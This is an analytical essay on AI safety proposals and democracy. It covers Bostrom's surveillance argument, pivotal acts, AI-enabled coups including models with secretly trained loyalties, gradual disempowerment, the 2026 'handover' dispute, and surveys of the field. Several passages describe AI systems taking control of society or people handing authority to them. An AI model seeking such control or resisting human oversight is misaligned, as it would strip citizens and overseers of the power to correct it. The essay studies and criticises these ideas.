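Proposals are closer to conduct than moral doctrines are, because anyone making a proposal has to say who would act, on whose authority, and who could stop them. The AI safety proposals that trouble critics most would give great power to the police, a few engineers or an AI system. Others, mostly from 2025 onwards, are meant to prevent anyone from gaining that much power. Each proposal has only a few authors, except for one public statement with many signatures, and some of the sharpest objections came from other people in the field.

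### Surveillance in a vulnerable world

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (a mixed blessing). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. To show that drawing one is possible, Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb at home.

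He hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent even crimes that almost everyone condemns, no world authority can make states cooperate on the gravest problems, and people have a wide range of motives. If one person in a million would use a home-made bomb, the world has about 8,000 potential bombers, and police who stopped 99.9% of them would still miss eight.

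Bostrom names four ways to stabilise such a world, which The Next Web (2019) called terrifying. Humanity could restrict technological development, ensure that no large population has the usual range of human motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing, or establish effective global governance. He expects more from policing and governance than from the other two. To illustrate the policing, he describes a "freedom tag" that everyone would wear around the neck. Software would screen its video and sound, and officers would check anything suspicious.

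Bostrom concludes that there is a "pro tanto" reason, one that other reasons may outweigh, to strengthen surveillance and preventive policing. He sees the same kind of reason to favour a global authority capable of decisive action, whether a dominant state or strong multilateral institutions. He leaves open whether either would be desirable overall and whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also discusses how governments could abuse such a system, and warns that building one for emergencies risks totalitarianism even if nobody intends to switch it on. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an EA Forum post, complains that critics often misread Bostrom, and quotes his remark that the reason is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable.

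Bostrom is therefore not proposing the freedom tag as a policy. Yet he treats constantly searching everyone without suspicion as a harm that a sufficiently probable danger could outweigh, and his conclusion doesn't require the consent of the people under surveillance. A civil-liberties lawyer would say that no government may do this. The paper supports the middle version of the claim, that some people in these communities treat rights as means to other ends or as interests that can be outweighed, but only for one influential philosopher.

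Others in effective altruism disputed his reasoning. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, another EA Forum post, argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that technological development does not have to continue. If only one person in a billion would use the bomb, the police would have to find eight people instead of 8,000. Restricting a dangerous technology would also burden the few companies that develop it, whereas the freedom tag burdens everyone.

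### Pivotal acts and the pursuit of power

Yudkowsky used the term "pivotal act" for a single action, usually with the help of advanced AI, that greatly improves humanity's chances of survival. His best-known example, from a 2022 essay, is using an AI to destroy all the world's graphics processors, the chips developers use to train AI models. He offered it as a stand-in, not a plan. The reasoning is that if one careful laboratory builds a powerful AI, careless ones will soon build their own, and governments will act too slowly to stop them. On this view, the careful laboratory must use its lead to stop everyone else. In his example, a few engineers would destroy other people's property all over the world without any legislature's permission.

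Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, objected in April 2022 that merely intending such an act does harm. If a laboratory plans to shut down its rivals by force, they have good reason to fear it, so they will share less with it and may race to get there first. Critch also argued that even if humanity needs a pivotal outcome, such as an end to reckless AI development, one group need not bring it about alone. Researchers could show the public and governments how dangerous the technology is, and governments could then use their legal authority to regulate the chips. Much of his argument is about consequences, but public-interest lawyers would share its conclusion that coercion belongs to accountable institutions.

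Yudkowsky has since called for an international agreement between governments to stop advanced AI, and MIRI campaigns for one. Such a treaty would be highly coercive, but states would have to negotiate and enforce it, and citizens could vote against the politicians who signed it.

The older idea still appears in arguments about Anthropic. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a pseudonymous LessWrong author, CA23 (2026), infers from the company's behaviour that it intends to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause to spend its lead on alignment research, and finally gamble on a pivotal act. CA23 calls this strategy deeply flawed, but also lists arguments in its favour. One is that people today are "not that moral", which CA23 offers as a plausible motive for Anthropic to gather power. A pseudonymous author's inference is poor evidence of what Anthropic plans, but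 better evidence that a LessWrong author can treat the public's moral failings as a reason for a company to hold power over them.

Richard Ngo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, made a broader criticism in 2024, arguing that the AI safety community is "structurally" power-seeking, meaning that it tends to take actions that significantly increase its power. His examples included raising large sums of money, seeking influence inside governments and AI companies, and preferring to hire people who already share its concerns. He argued that outsiders cannot easily tell a group that gathers power for everyone's good from one that gathers it for itself, because both do the same things. He did not accuse the community's members of being selfish or even mistaken.

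Ngo acknowledged that every advocacy group seeks some power. A civil-rights organisation does so, for example, when it places its lawyers in a new administration. He thought the AI safety community did it more than most because it reasons more from consequences, feels more urgency and focuses on elites. He predicted that society would resist, and advised the community to put more weight on legitimacy, for example by informing the public and designing ways to keep power dispersed. His essay is an insider's judgement, not a measurement. Its most useful point here is that a group can seek power and still sincerely hold democratic values, so evidence about one doesn't settle the other.

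### Preventing a seizure of power

Forethought, a small research organisation in Oxford, directly addressed the dispersal of power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. People who want to seize a state have always needed soldiers and officials to obey them, and many coups fail because too few do. If AI systems can fight, administer and plan, that check disappears. The potential coup leaders discussed in the paper include heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

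| Route to a coup | How it works | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to a leader | A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally | Rules that military and government AI must obey the law and refuse to help with a coup |
| Secret loyalty | An insider trains a hidden allegiance into a model, which other institutions then adopt | Independent audits of models, and security against tampering within the company |
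| Exclusive access | A few people keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them for strategy, weapons or hacking | Sharing capabilities among several independent bodies, and outside oversight of AI projects |

Much like constitutions, these safeguards make rulers answer to law and divide power so that no one can use it alone. Forethought also treats an AI company's own chief executive as a possible threat, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the movement simply wants its friends in charge. The proposals would limit even well-meaning laboratories, including one that planned a pivotal act, so they go further than opposing coups, which a sceptic could say everyone does.

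*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025), describes how people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and create. If companies replaced most of their workers with AI, the state would draw its revenue from AI companies instead of wages. It would then have less reason to keep its citizens educated, healthy or content, as with some governments that rely on oil revenue. Citizens might still vote, but the state would no longer need them, and AI companies could use their great wealth to influence the laws. Each change would make the next harder to resist, even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

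Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people retain, limiting the influence of AI, and strengthening democratic institutions. They regard a permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe in its own right. This goes further than supporting elections only because they reduce some other risk. It still falls short of a commitment to democracy, since a dictator's rule is also human influence. Trade unionists would nonetheless recognise the argument about taxes and labour.

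In 2025 MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, urged the movement to take up priorities beyond alignment, including AI-enabled coups, the preservation of democracy, gradual disempowerment, AI welfare and the governance of space. He suggested that 30% or more of its teaching material should cover causes outside its established ones, and that about 15% of its people should work mainly on such causes for now. He also acknowledged that almost no trained people were available for many of these areas, which supports the weakest version of the claim, that these institutions have not made democracy a priority.

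He argues for these areas by comparing them with other opportunities to do good. He thinks they are important and neglected, and he expects people to switch areas again if the evidence changes. He describes himself as unusually keen on them, and admits that his main arguments may look weak to someone who thinks AI is very likely to seize control. An organisation that adopted democracy as a cause for these reasons might drop it for a better one, although its staff could still obey the law and respect elections as limits on everything they did.

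The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement on superintelligence has much wider support, with tens of thousands of signatures from well beyond the safety community, though signing required very little of most people. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". These conditions are separate, so the ban would stay if every scientist agreed that a system was safe but the public still did not want it. That gives the public a veto that doesn't depend on expert opinion, which Kolodny and Christiano ask for and a pure instrumentalist would not grant. But the statement does not specify whether buy-in means an opinion poll, an act of parliament or a referendum, or what happens if Americans agree and Indians do not.

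### The handover dispute of November 2026

By late 2026 AI companies and their critics were arguing about "handover", the idea that people should let AI systems take charge of society's direction. On 25 November Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Mills reported that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. She cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions and did not say how many employees shared this view.

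Mills also collected remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He told CBS that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy if adversaries used them first. In a 2024 essay, he imagined one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people. But he also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people make worse decisions. Someone who valued self-government only for the quality of its decisions would need another reason to want people in charge in those cases.

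Amodei answered the same day. Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Newsweek, 2026) quoted him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to "surrender human free will". He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. An Axios spokesperson told Newsweek that it stood by its report, which had covered Anthropic's response at length. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks on the topic. He did refer readers to other essays and interviews in which he had argued for democratic oversight.

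His main defence was that Axios had confused AI governing society, which he opposes, with AI completing a task. According to Axios' follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he thinks more autonomy in completing tasks is clearly desirable in many cases, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, but he would slow or stop some uses to protect jobs.

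Whether people can still reverse a delegation is a better test of whether they have kept the power to govern than whether someone calls the delegated work a task. A legislature that licenses driverless cars keeps that power because it can withdraw the licences next year. An AI that decides how to distribute most people's income is also completing a task, but citizens who depend on it might find it very hard to take the decision back. Amodei partly accepts this test, since he wants meaningful human supervision when AI helps to build its successors. Anthropic has said that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September, so it already faces the problem.

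Both sides had commercial reasons for what they said. Anthropic had sold shares to the public a week earlier, and Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" while doing nothing different in their products. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him about the slogans, according to *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, a prominent writer on AI in the rationalist community, thought Axios' phrase "top AI executives" largely meant OpenAI. In *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he called Axios' framing uncharitable, because anyone who uses an AI to write software already leaves some decisions to it. He found the denial consistent with Amodei's public record.

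Mowshowitz also reported that Jan Leike, a safety researcher at Anthropic, and Boaz Barak, who has a similar job at OpenAI, reject handover. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, wants companies to tell the government how much of their research they have automated. But Mowshowitz saw no workable way to build superintelligence and stay in charge of it. Apart from not building it, every alternative he knew of seemed to him at least as bad. He thought companies talk about doing something democratic because they have no better plan.

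People who expect a handover do not necessarily want one. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive and former White House adviser, told Mills that the expectation was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, though only some people there thought a handover would be good. He calls this expectation the "silent consensus", and urged listeners to reject it in a Harvard lecture that he later adapted as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share it because they think the outcome is "inevitable", not because they think it is good. Ball works for Anthropic's main competitor, but his distinction is fair to both companies. A person who has given up on human control may still care about democracy, although resignation among the people who build the technology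 could help bring about a handover.

After moving to San Francisco, the biologist and essayist Ruxandra Teslo encountered both reluctant and willing acceptance of rule by AI. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) opens with an employee of a large AI laboratory who told her that rule by a benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome", but that he could see no other. She contrasts him with Scott Alexander, who has written that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would prefer to let it decide humanity's course and its own. Alexander's condition is demanding, but it does not specify who would have to be satisfied. Teslo asks how most of humanity would consent to such a regime, and what democracy would mean under it.

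Connor Williams had already argued that effective altruists are too open to handover when he rejected Amodei's denial in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026). He thinks readers can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and says that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. He calls the view mainstream in effective altruism and repeats Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports it. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she published her essay, and her figure is a newcomer's impression, not a survey result. Even if it is right, most of the community does not support handover.

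### Utilitarians and a vote for human control

In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks imagines that the public votes to limit the power of AI systems and keep people in control of every part of society. A utilitarian who thinks AI systems would govern better, or could enjoy vastly more happiness than people, may see the vote as a disastrous mistake that locks in human rule. Hendrycks fears that such a person, working inside an AI company, might release systems capable of taking control anyway. Doing so would override a democratic decision, and a conflict like this shows whether a person's commitment to democracy is core or instrumental.

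His evidence that anyone would do it is weaker. He cites the philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who argues for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because they are more likely than people to answer moral questions correctly. He also quotes Davidson's view that "human takeover might be worse than AI takeover", but notes that Davidson was comparing AI with a single human ruler, not a democracy. Davidson co-wrote the work on preventing coups, and Adelstein has also worked at Forethought. Fear of a human dictator can lead some people to demand checks and balances and others to prefer rule by a benevolent AI, and even a small organisation may include people with each view.

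Hendrycks takes his numbers from Critch, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior. Critch estimates that another 5% or so accept it because they think AI would be fitter to survive. These are one researcher's guesses about AI professionals in general, many of whom don't work on AI safety.

Effective altruists answered him in the comments on *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, an EA Forum post that recommended his article as fair, well-informed criticism. One commenter found effective altruists "almost obsessively" worried about human extinction, and argued that a utilitarian can favour human control because AI systems may be incapable of happiness, may suffer, or may not create a good future. Another pointed out that anyone who wants a universe of happy machines still has to solve alignment first,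 since a misaligned AI would pursue goals unrelated to happiness. These replies weaken the prediction that utilitarians will want to hand over power soon. But the commenters did not answer the question about the vote. They gave reasons for a utilitarian to agree with the public, without saying what to do when the two disagree.

Hendrycks, a critic of utilitarianism, recommends "Eigenism", the theory that people should care about others in proportion to how closely they are connected to them. One commenter objected that this could justify favouring one's own sex, race or nation, and that the theory's paper gives a family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from other cultures combined. Another pointed out that impartial ethics would have required slave owners to free their slaves. Civil-rights law depends on strangers having equal standing, so the utilitarians are closer to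 it on this point than Hendrycks is.

Hendrycks' remedy raises a civil-rights problem. He wants the public to regard utilitarian influence in the AI industry as a severe "insider threat", and suggests that it may eventually be wise for the government to block it. Excluding people from work because of their moral philosophy would punish belief, whereas a rule against sabotaging human control would apply to everyone's conduct. Civil-liberties groups have opposed punishing belief since the loyalty tests of the Cold War.

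*“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) argues that many people who oppose humanity's replacement by AI still want "posthumans", such as uploaded or technologically enhanced people, to take humanity's place. Torres, who criticises the whole field from outside, attributes a shared worldview here, as in earlier writing, to people who may hold only part of it. Still, preventing machines from ruling would not necessarily give the public more say.

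### Whose values "democratic AI" represents

Andy Masley argues in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* that a community's demand for control can hide one group's wish to impose its own values. Masley, who has led an effective altruism group in Washington, calls himself a zealot for liberal democracy. He contrasts "pluralist" democracy, which gives people with different beliefs some control and protects them from one another, with a "homogenizing" kind, which means finding out what the good majority believes and making everyone else comply.

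Masley imagines a town that votes on every new building. Four-fifths of its people are Catholic and a tenth are Muslim, and the Muslims want to build a mosque. If most Catholics think Islam is a false religion, the mosque will probably lose. Masley sees the same impulse in campaigners who say that "no one is asking for" data centres, although about a quarter of Americans report using chatbots every day. In his view, such campaigners treat AI users as if they were not part of the public, so that their wishes need not count.

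The mosque shows democracy and civil rights in conflict, but public-interest lawyers would side with Masley, since they regularly sue towns that obstruct mosques. A data centre is different because it shares the electricity grid, water supply and land with its neighbours, and nobody has a basic right to build one. Masley replies that data centres burden their neighbours no more than other industries do. If so, residents are mistaken about the facts, but they are still taking part in democracy when they vote on a mistaken belief.

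His objection is stronger against the idea that chatbots should reflect majority opinion. An AI that spoke for the median American would be unsure about evolution, he writes, and more Americans view Jefferson Davis, the president of the slaveholding Confederacy, favourably than unfavourably. Many progressives who ask for democratic AI would dislike such a chatbot. A civil-rights group that wants a chatbot to describe slavery accurately, whatever most people believe, puts truth and equal respect ahead of majority preference, as it would in court.

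Masley thinks citizens have a right to democratic control over extreme risks from AI, just as they do over whether their neighbours may own nuclear weapons. He also sees the growing power of OpenAI and Anthropic as a threat to pluralism. Someone still has to decide which uses of AI are private choices and which endanger everyone. This is difficult because people who disagree about the danger will draw the line in different places.

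Sharing that decision with the public also means sharing it with people whom one side finds offensive. Masley quotes an interview in which DeepMind co-founder Suleyman recalls Google's outside ethics board, which had nine independent members and no power to block anything Google did. Campaigners demanded the removal of one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her remarks about gay and transgender people. Three other members resigned, and the board collapsed within a week. Suleyman says Google's parent company, Alphabet, then lost interest in a plan to turn DeepMind into a "global interest company" with a legal duty to consider everyone its decisions affected. The campaigners were defending the equal standing of a minority, while Suleyman thought he was giving the wider public a voice.

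## Surveys, interviews and studies of publications

Claims about how many people in these communities hold a view are usually based on impressions, such as Teslo's estimate of support for a handover to AI. Surveys reach more people, and effective altruists answer a lot of them. Interviews and analyses of published papers show how the two movements see each other and how often their researchers work together. But hardly any of this research covers people's views on elections, courts and rights.

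### Where members place themselves politically

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to effective altruism, runs the EA Survey. The 2024 edition, the latest with a question on politics, had 2,078 respondents. About 70% placed themselves on the left or centre-left, 11.9% in the centre and 4.5% on the right or centre-right, while 7.3% chose "libertarian". Respondents volunteer, and nobody knows the movement's true make-up, so the survey's researchers cannot tell how representative the sample is. They suspect that less committed members are under-represented.

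The number of respondents had fallen sharply since 2022, and one reader suggested that many leftists had quit over the movement's scandals. To check, the researchers looked for the same people in both surveys. They could not trace 77% of those who had chosen "left" in 2022, compared with 73% of the centre-left and 74% of the centrists, so leftists were not much more likely to disappear. Of the 228 "left" respondents they did trace, 61 had moved to "centre-left".

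AE Studio, a company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 250 effective altruists and 125 technical alignment researchers in 2024. It recruited nearly all of them through posts on the EA Forum and LessWrong, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. About 80% of the effective altruists and 55% of the alignment researchers called themselves at least somewhat progressive, while only two effective altruists and four alignment researchers called themselves conservative. One reader expected such a survey to attract mainly junior people with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about three-quarters of the alignment researchers had done this work for more than a year, and that the group included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

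These results make it hard to describe effective altruism as a branch of the Tech Right. They are much weaker evidence of views on democracy. Two people could both tick "left" even if one wanted an expert panel to set AI policy and the other wanted to put it to a vote. A libertarian might care more than either of them about whether the police need a warrant. The 61 people who moved to "centre-left" may not have changed their minds about elections or courts.

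AE Studio also asked respondents to predict how their own community would answer. The effective altruists expected the others to rate AI and other existential risks as the most promising causes, but the sample favoured global health, animal welfare, and work on choosing causes and giving effectively. Only about a quarter agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, while respondents had predicted more than 40%. Alignment researchers also misjudged their colleagues. Most did not expect AGI within five years, but they thought that their colleagues did.

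If members misjudge one another this badly, a newcomer's or a rival company's estimate of what "the community" thinks about handover deserves little confidence. AE Studio attributed the misjudgment to effective altruists mistaking major funders' priorities for those of members. A survey of members is therefore also a poor guide to what funders prioritize.

### Questions about democracy and rights

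No published survey of effective altruists or alignment researchers appears to include direct questions about democracy, the rule of law or civil rights. The EA Survey comes closest, with eight statements of principle that respondents rate on a five-point scale. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025) reports that respondents were split into two opposing camps on whether effects on the very long-term future matter most in doing good, though the average response was neutral. On average, they were also neutral about ignoring risk when choosing how to do good, and mildly sceptical that the movement should defer to mainstream experts on most topics. Other statements concern digital minds and whether ants can feel pain.

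Someone who agreed with the statements about the far future and risk would accept much of the arithmetic that AlgorithmWatch criticises. But none of the eight statements is about the premise that threatens rights, which is that only expected value determines what we ought to do. The statement about experts is hard to interpret. Pedersen and Moss found that people who gave AI risks a high priority were more likely to reject deference to experts, but those people might trust the public more than mainstream experts, or they might trust only themselves.

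In its 2020 survey, Rethink Priorities asked an open-ended question about whether any other causes should be priorities for the movement, and sorted 442 of the answers into categories. Safeguarding democracy or preventing authoritarianism was one of the two most common specific suggestions, alongside better decision-making and institutional reform. Some members evidently wanted the movement to take up democracy and thought it had not yet done so. These answers concern democracy as a cause to work on, not as a limit on how to pursue other causes.

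AE Studio gave alignment researchers and effective altruists a psychological questionnaire that scores compassion, liberty and traditionalism. Both groups scored high on compassion and low on traditionalism. Many civil-rights lawyers probably would too. Alignment researchers scored higher on liberty than effective altruists did. Liberty is the trait closest to a commitment to democracy and rights, but a person who values it highly may resent an elected government's rules as much as a dictator's. More than 60% of the alignment researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, and the liberty score was the best single predictor of their views on this question.

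A newer survey covers a much smaller and more senior group. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety surveyed attendees, 59 of whom allowed their answers to be published. Asked where the field should put more or less effort, 43 of the 59 wanted more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Support for more work was weaker for every other risk. One researcher objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views, circulated memos promoting this concern, and then reported that leaders agreed about it. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

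People can fear a dictator without being committed to democracy, as some comments on another question illustrate. The organisers asked how likely human extinction or "permanent human disempowerment" was before 2100, and several respondents explained what they would count as disempowerment. One would not count a future in which people's considered preferences still had a major influence, even if the people of today were gone. Another excluded a future in which humanity deliberately gave power to a successor species that kept many human values. Under both definitions, AI systems could make all the decisions without disempowering anyone, provided they respected human preferences or values. Kolodny would object that people in such a world have a superior, however kind it is. Two comments can't show how common this way of thinking is among the 59, let alone in the wider safety community.

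Researchers could turn Hendrycks' imagined vote for human control into a direct question by asking whether an AI company should obey the vote even if its staff were convinced that the result would be a disaster. They would also need to ask people who work for civil-rights and consumer groups a comparable question. A finding that 20% of alignment researchers would ignore the vote would suggest that they are less committed to democracy than civil-rights lawyers if 2% of the lawyers would ignore a vote they thought disastrous, but not if 40% would.

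### The Packard interviews and the "missing middle"

The public-interest movement seems to have no equivalent of the EA Survey. The closest thing is a study by Shevin and colleagues, who interviewed 40 funders, researchers, advocates and technologists in the summer and autumn of 2025. The interviews were commissioned by the Packard Foundation, where Born and Kirby work. Shevin used to work for the Ford Foundation and is on the board of TechTonic Justice, and the interviewees included someone from each of those organisations. Packard and Ford are both major donors to the movement, so the study is largely the movement's account of itself.

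Shevin and colleagues list the people they interviewed but quote them anonymously. The list includes a researcher from Gebru's institute, Ajeya Cotra of Coefficient Giving, and Dean Ball, who had not yet joined OpenAI. One interviewee expects essentially every institution older than AI to disappear within about 20 years. Readers can't tell whether a civil-rights advocate, an AI safety grantmaker or a former White House adviser made this prediction, so the quotations are of little use for comparing the two movements.

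The interviewees used "democracy" in three overlapping senses:

- Political equality and rights, including fair elections, civil liberties and protection for minorities.
- Enough economic security and dignity for people to take part in civic life.
- Public institutions that keep their promises and respond to what the public tells them.

The second sense of "democracy" is broader than government by political equals, and few AI safety organisations would claim to work on it. Even in this sample, some people were uneasy with the word. "I don't think 'democracy' appears on our website," one said, explaining that colleagues had debated whether they were building democracy or just helping communities govern themselves as they chose.

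Fewer than a tenth of the interviewees (three people at most) prioritized superintelligent or runaway AI. Shevin and colleagues suggest this may be because their sample leaned heavily towards funders concerned with nearer-term risks. The study is therefore much better evidence of the public-interest movement's views than of AI safety funders' views.

The phrase "missing middle" comes from an interviewee who complained that too few people both expect AI to bring enormous change and work on what that change would do to democracy. This person takes drastic near-term disruption seriously, and listed many problems that would remain even if nobody lost control of AI. AI might strengthen authoritarian governments or help terrorists, and if it put more than 85% of people out of work, the state would need a new tax base and citizens would need a new basis for taking part in politics. According to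 this interviewee, the people who expect AI to change everything work on existential risk, while those who might think about democracy and jobs mostly don't believe that AI is very capable.

On this account, different forecasts about AI divide the movements. An advocate who thinks AI is overrated and a researcher who thinks it could take over the world might agree entirely about the value of elections but work on different problems. These forecasts can change quickly. Shevin and colleagues note that AI systems improved rapidly after the interviews, especially at writing code and carrying out tasks with little supervision, so fewer people may now believe that AI isn't very good.

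Shevin and colleagues see possible common ground in the idea of gradual disempowerment. Most of their interviewees were already worried about how much governments, companies and individuals were leaving to AI systems that are far from superintelligent. One interviewee saw no fundamental difference between the fear that AI will erase human agency and the fear that a small, homogeneous group will use AI to take agency from most other Americans. The study also identifies shared priorities in holding companies accountable, testing AI systems better, and providing redress for people they harm.

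Agreement on testing, however, does not settle who should do it. One interviewee accused Anthropic of "essentially making a play to capture the measurement conversation" about AI's economic effects by encouraging researchers to rely on data from its own platform. Someone in AI safety might welcome the same data as a rare act of openness. Other interviewees did not want the two communities brought together, or at least not by funders. They thought pressure to agree had already produced groupthink and reduced the money reaching good organisations.

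### Who writes papers with whom

Academic papers provide much more evidence, because they record who works with whom. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They looked for 114 terms from AI safety, such as "reward hacking" and "existential risk", and 102 from AI ethics, such as "algorithmic bias" and "human rights". They then used a language model to remove papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. They classed papers with terms from only one list as pure safety (44.6%) or pure ethics (45.9%), and the other 9.5% as mixed.

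They then mapped the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers, linking any two who had co-written one. They report that 83.1% of links joined people in the same camp, more than chance would produce, and conclude that the two fields are deeply insular.

This figure leaves out the 2,328 of 4,564 authors (51%) whom Roytburg and Miller classed as mixed. Their published percentages are consistent with one another if links to these authors are excluded. For every 100 links between a safety specialist and an ethics specialist, there were about 277 between two safety specialists and 214 between two ethics specialists, so 491 of every 591 links, or 83.1%, stayed within a camp. The count of mixed authors is probably too high, though, because a single term from the other camp's list is enough to class someone as mixed.

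Roytburg and Miller also describe the link between the camps as extremely fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the camps. But most networks depend on a few well-connected people. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the paths, so the division between safety and ethics explains little of this concentration.

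They also measured how many steps it takes to get from one researcher to another through their co-authors:

| Pair of researchers | Connected within 3 steps | Within 5 steps | Within 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two safety specialists | 4.1% | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| Two ethics specialists | 2.3% | 15.0% | 29.5% |
| One of each | 1.8% | 16.9% | 33.8% |

With random labels, 21.5% of mixed pairs would have been within five steps, so the gap is real but modest. An ethics specialist was slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety specialist than of another ethics specialist.

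Even if the two groups never wrote papers together, that would not show that they hold different values. People write papers with colleagues who share their department, methods and grants. Tax lawyers and criminal lawyers seldom write articles together, yet both may believe in the rule of law. People who work together can also disagree about values, as the example of Forethought shows.

The method also could not have detected a safety specialist who cares about rights, because "human rights" is on the ethics list. A safety researcher who wrote about human rights would have been classed as a mixed author and excluded from the 83.1% calculation. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that they measured social and institutional separation, and that ideas may still pass between people who never write together.

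### Shared problems and separate topics

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined the topics of AI ethics and safety papers. They collected 1,775 ethics papers from the field's two main conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and the work of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Unlike Roytburg and Miller, they included papers that had not been peer reviewed. Much safety research is published this way.

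They distinguish between linking the two communities, reconciling their moral and political outlooks, and finding "bridging problems", meaning research questions that matter to both. They studied only the bridging problems. They write that comparing values would take sociological and anthropological fieldwork, which has begun on AI safety but is largely lacking for AI ethics.

A language model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how directly it engaged with the other field and one for how far it combined the two fields' concerns. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted scores of 3 and 4 as high, which sorted the papers into four groups.

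| Group | Engages with the other field | Combines their concerns | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Yes | No | 26 | 6 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | No | Yes | 24 | 48 |
| Critical bridging | Yes | Yes | 21 | 38 |
| Disengagement | No | No | 95.4% of all papers | |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define "disengagement" as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores can't distinguish refusal from having no reason to discuss the other field. A paper on whether a hiring program disadvantages women has no particular reason to discuss runaway AI, and 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never referred to the other field. The scores are also fairly uncertain. When the two researchers checked 272 papers by hand, they agreed only moderately with the model until they read its reasoning and revised some of their own judgements.

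Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's framing outright. Some argued that worry about future catastrophe hides the harm that AI already does. This pattern fits the public quarrel, but it rests on 26 papers out of more than 1,700. Even the 163 papers outside the disengaged group rarely disputed a particular danger or remedy. According to a second model's coding, which nobody checked independently, they endorsed 71% of those they discussed, accepted 26% with qualifications and contested just over 1%.

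AI ethics and AI safety researchers both study why AI systems are hard to understand, why published tests of them can mislead, how criminals might misuse them, and flaws in the rules that govern them. Neither shared nor separate topics show whether the two fields have the same values. On governance, ethics researchers mostly ask who is liable for harm, while safety researchers mostly ask whether a system is robust and reliable.

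The most relevant difference for the claim about democracy is participation. Methods that involve people in designing the AI systems that affect them are common in ethics papers and almost entirely absent from safety papers. The same is true of concern about people who have no way to challenge an automated decision. This gives the weakest version of the claim only mild support, because much of the safety collection is technical work with nobody obvious to consult.

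The two fields engage with each other most directly on the question of whose values an AI system should follow. Papers that bridge them often take a technique from safety research, such as training a model to predict what people prefer, and apply it to the moral question of whose preferences should count. The confrontational papers often express doubt that anyone can combine a whole society's conflicting values into a single target for a machine. Citizens have the same argument about elections, which also turn conflicting wishes into one result, but an election's result can be changed at the next one.

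Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend five subjects for joint research: what tests of AI systems can prove, how one safeguard can undermine another, how openly developers should release powerful models, whether systems that are safe individually are also safe together, and how the public can oversee companies that are racing one another. Conflicts between safeguards already affect civil rights, since some methods of stopping language models from producing abusive text have biased them against marginalised groups.

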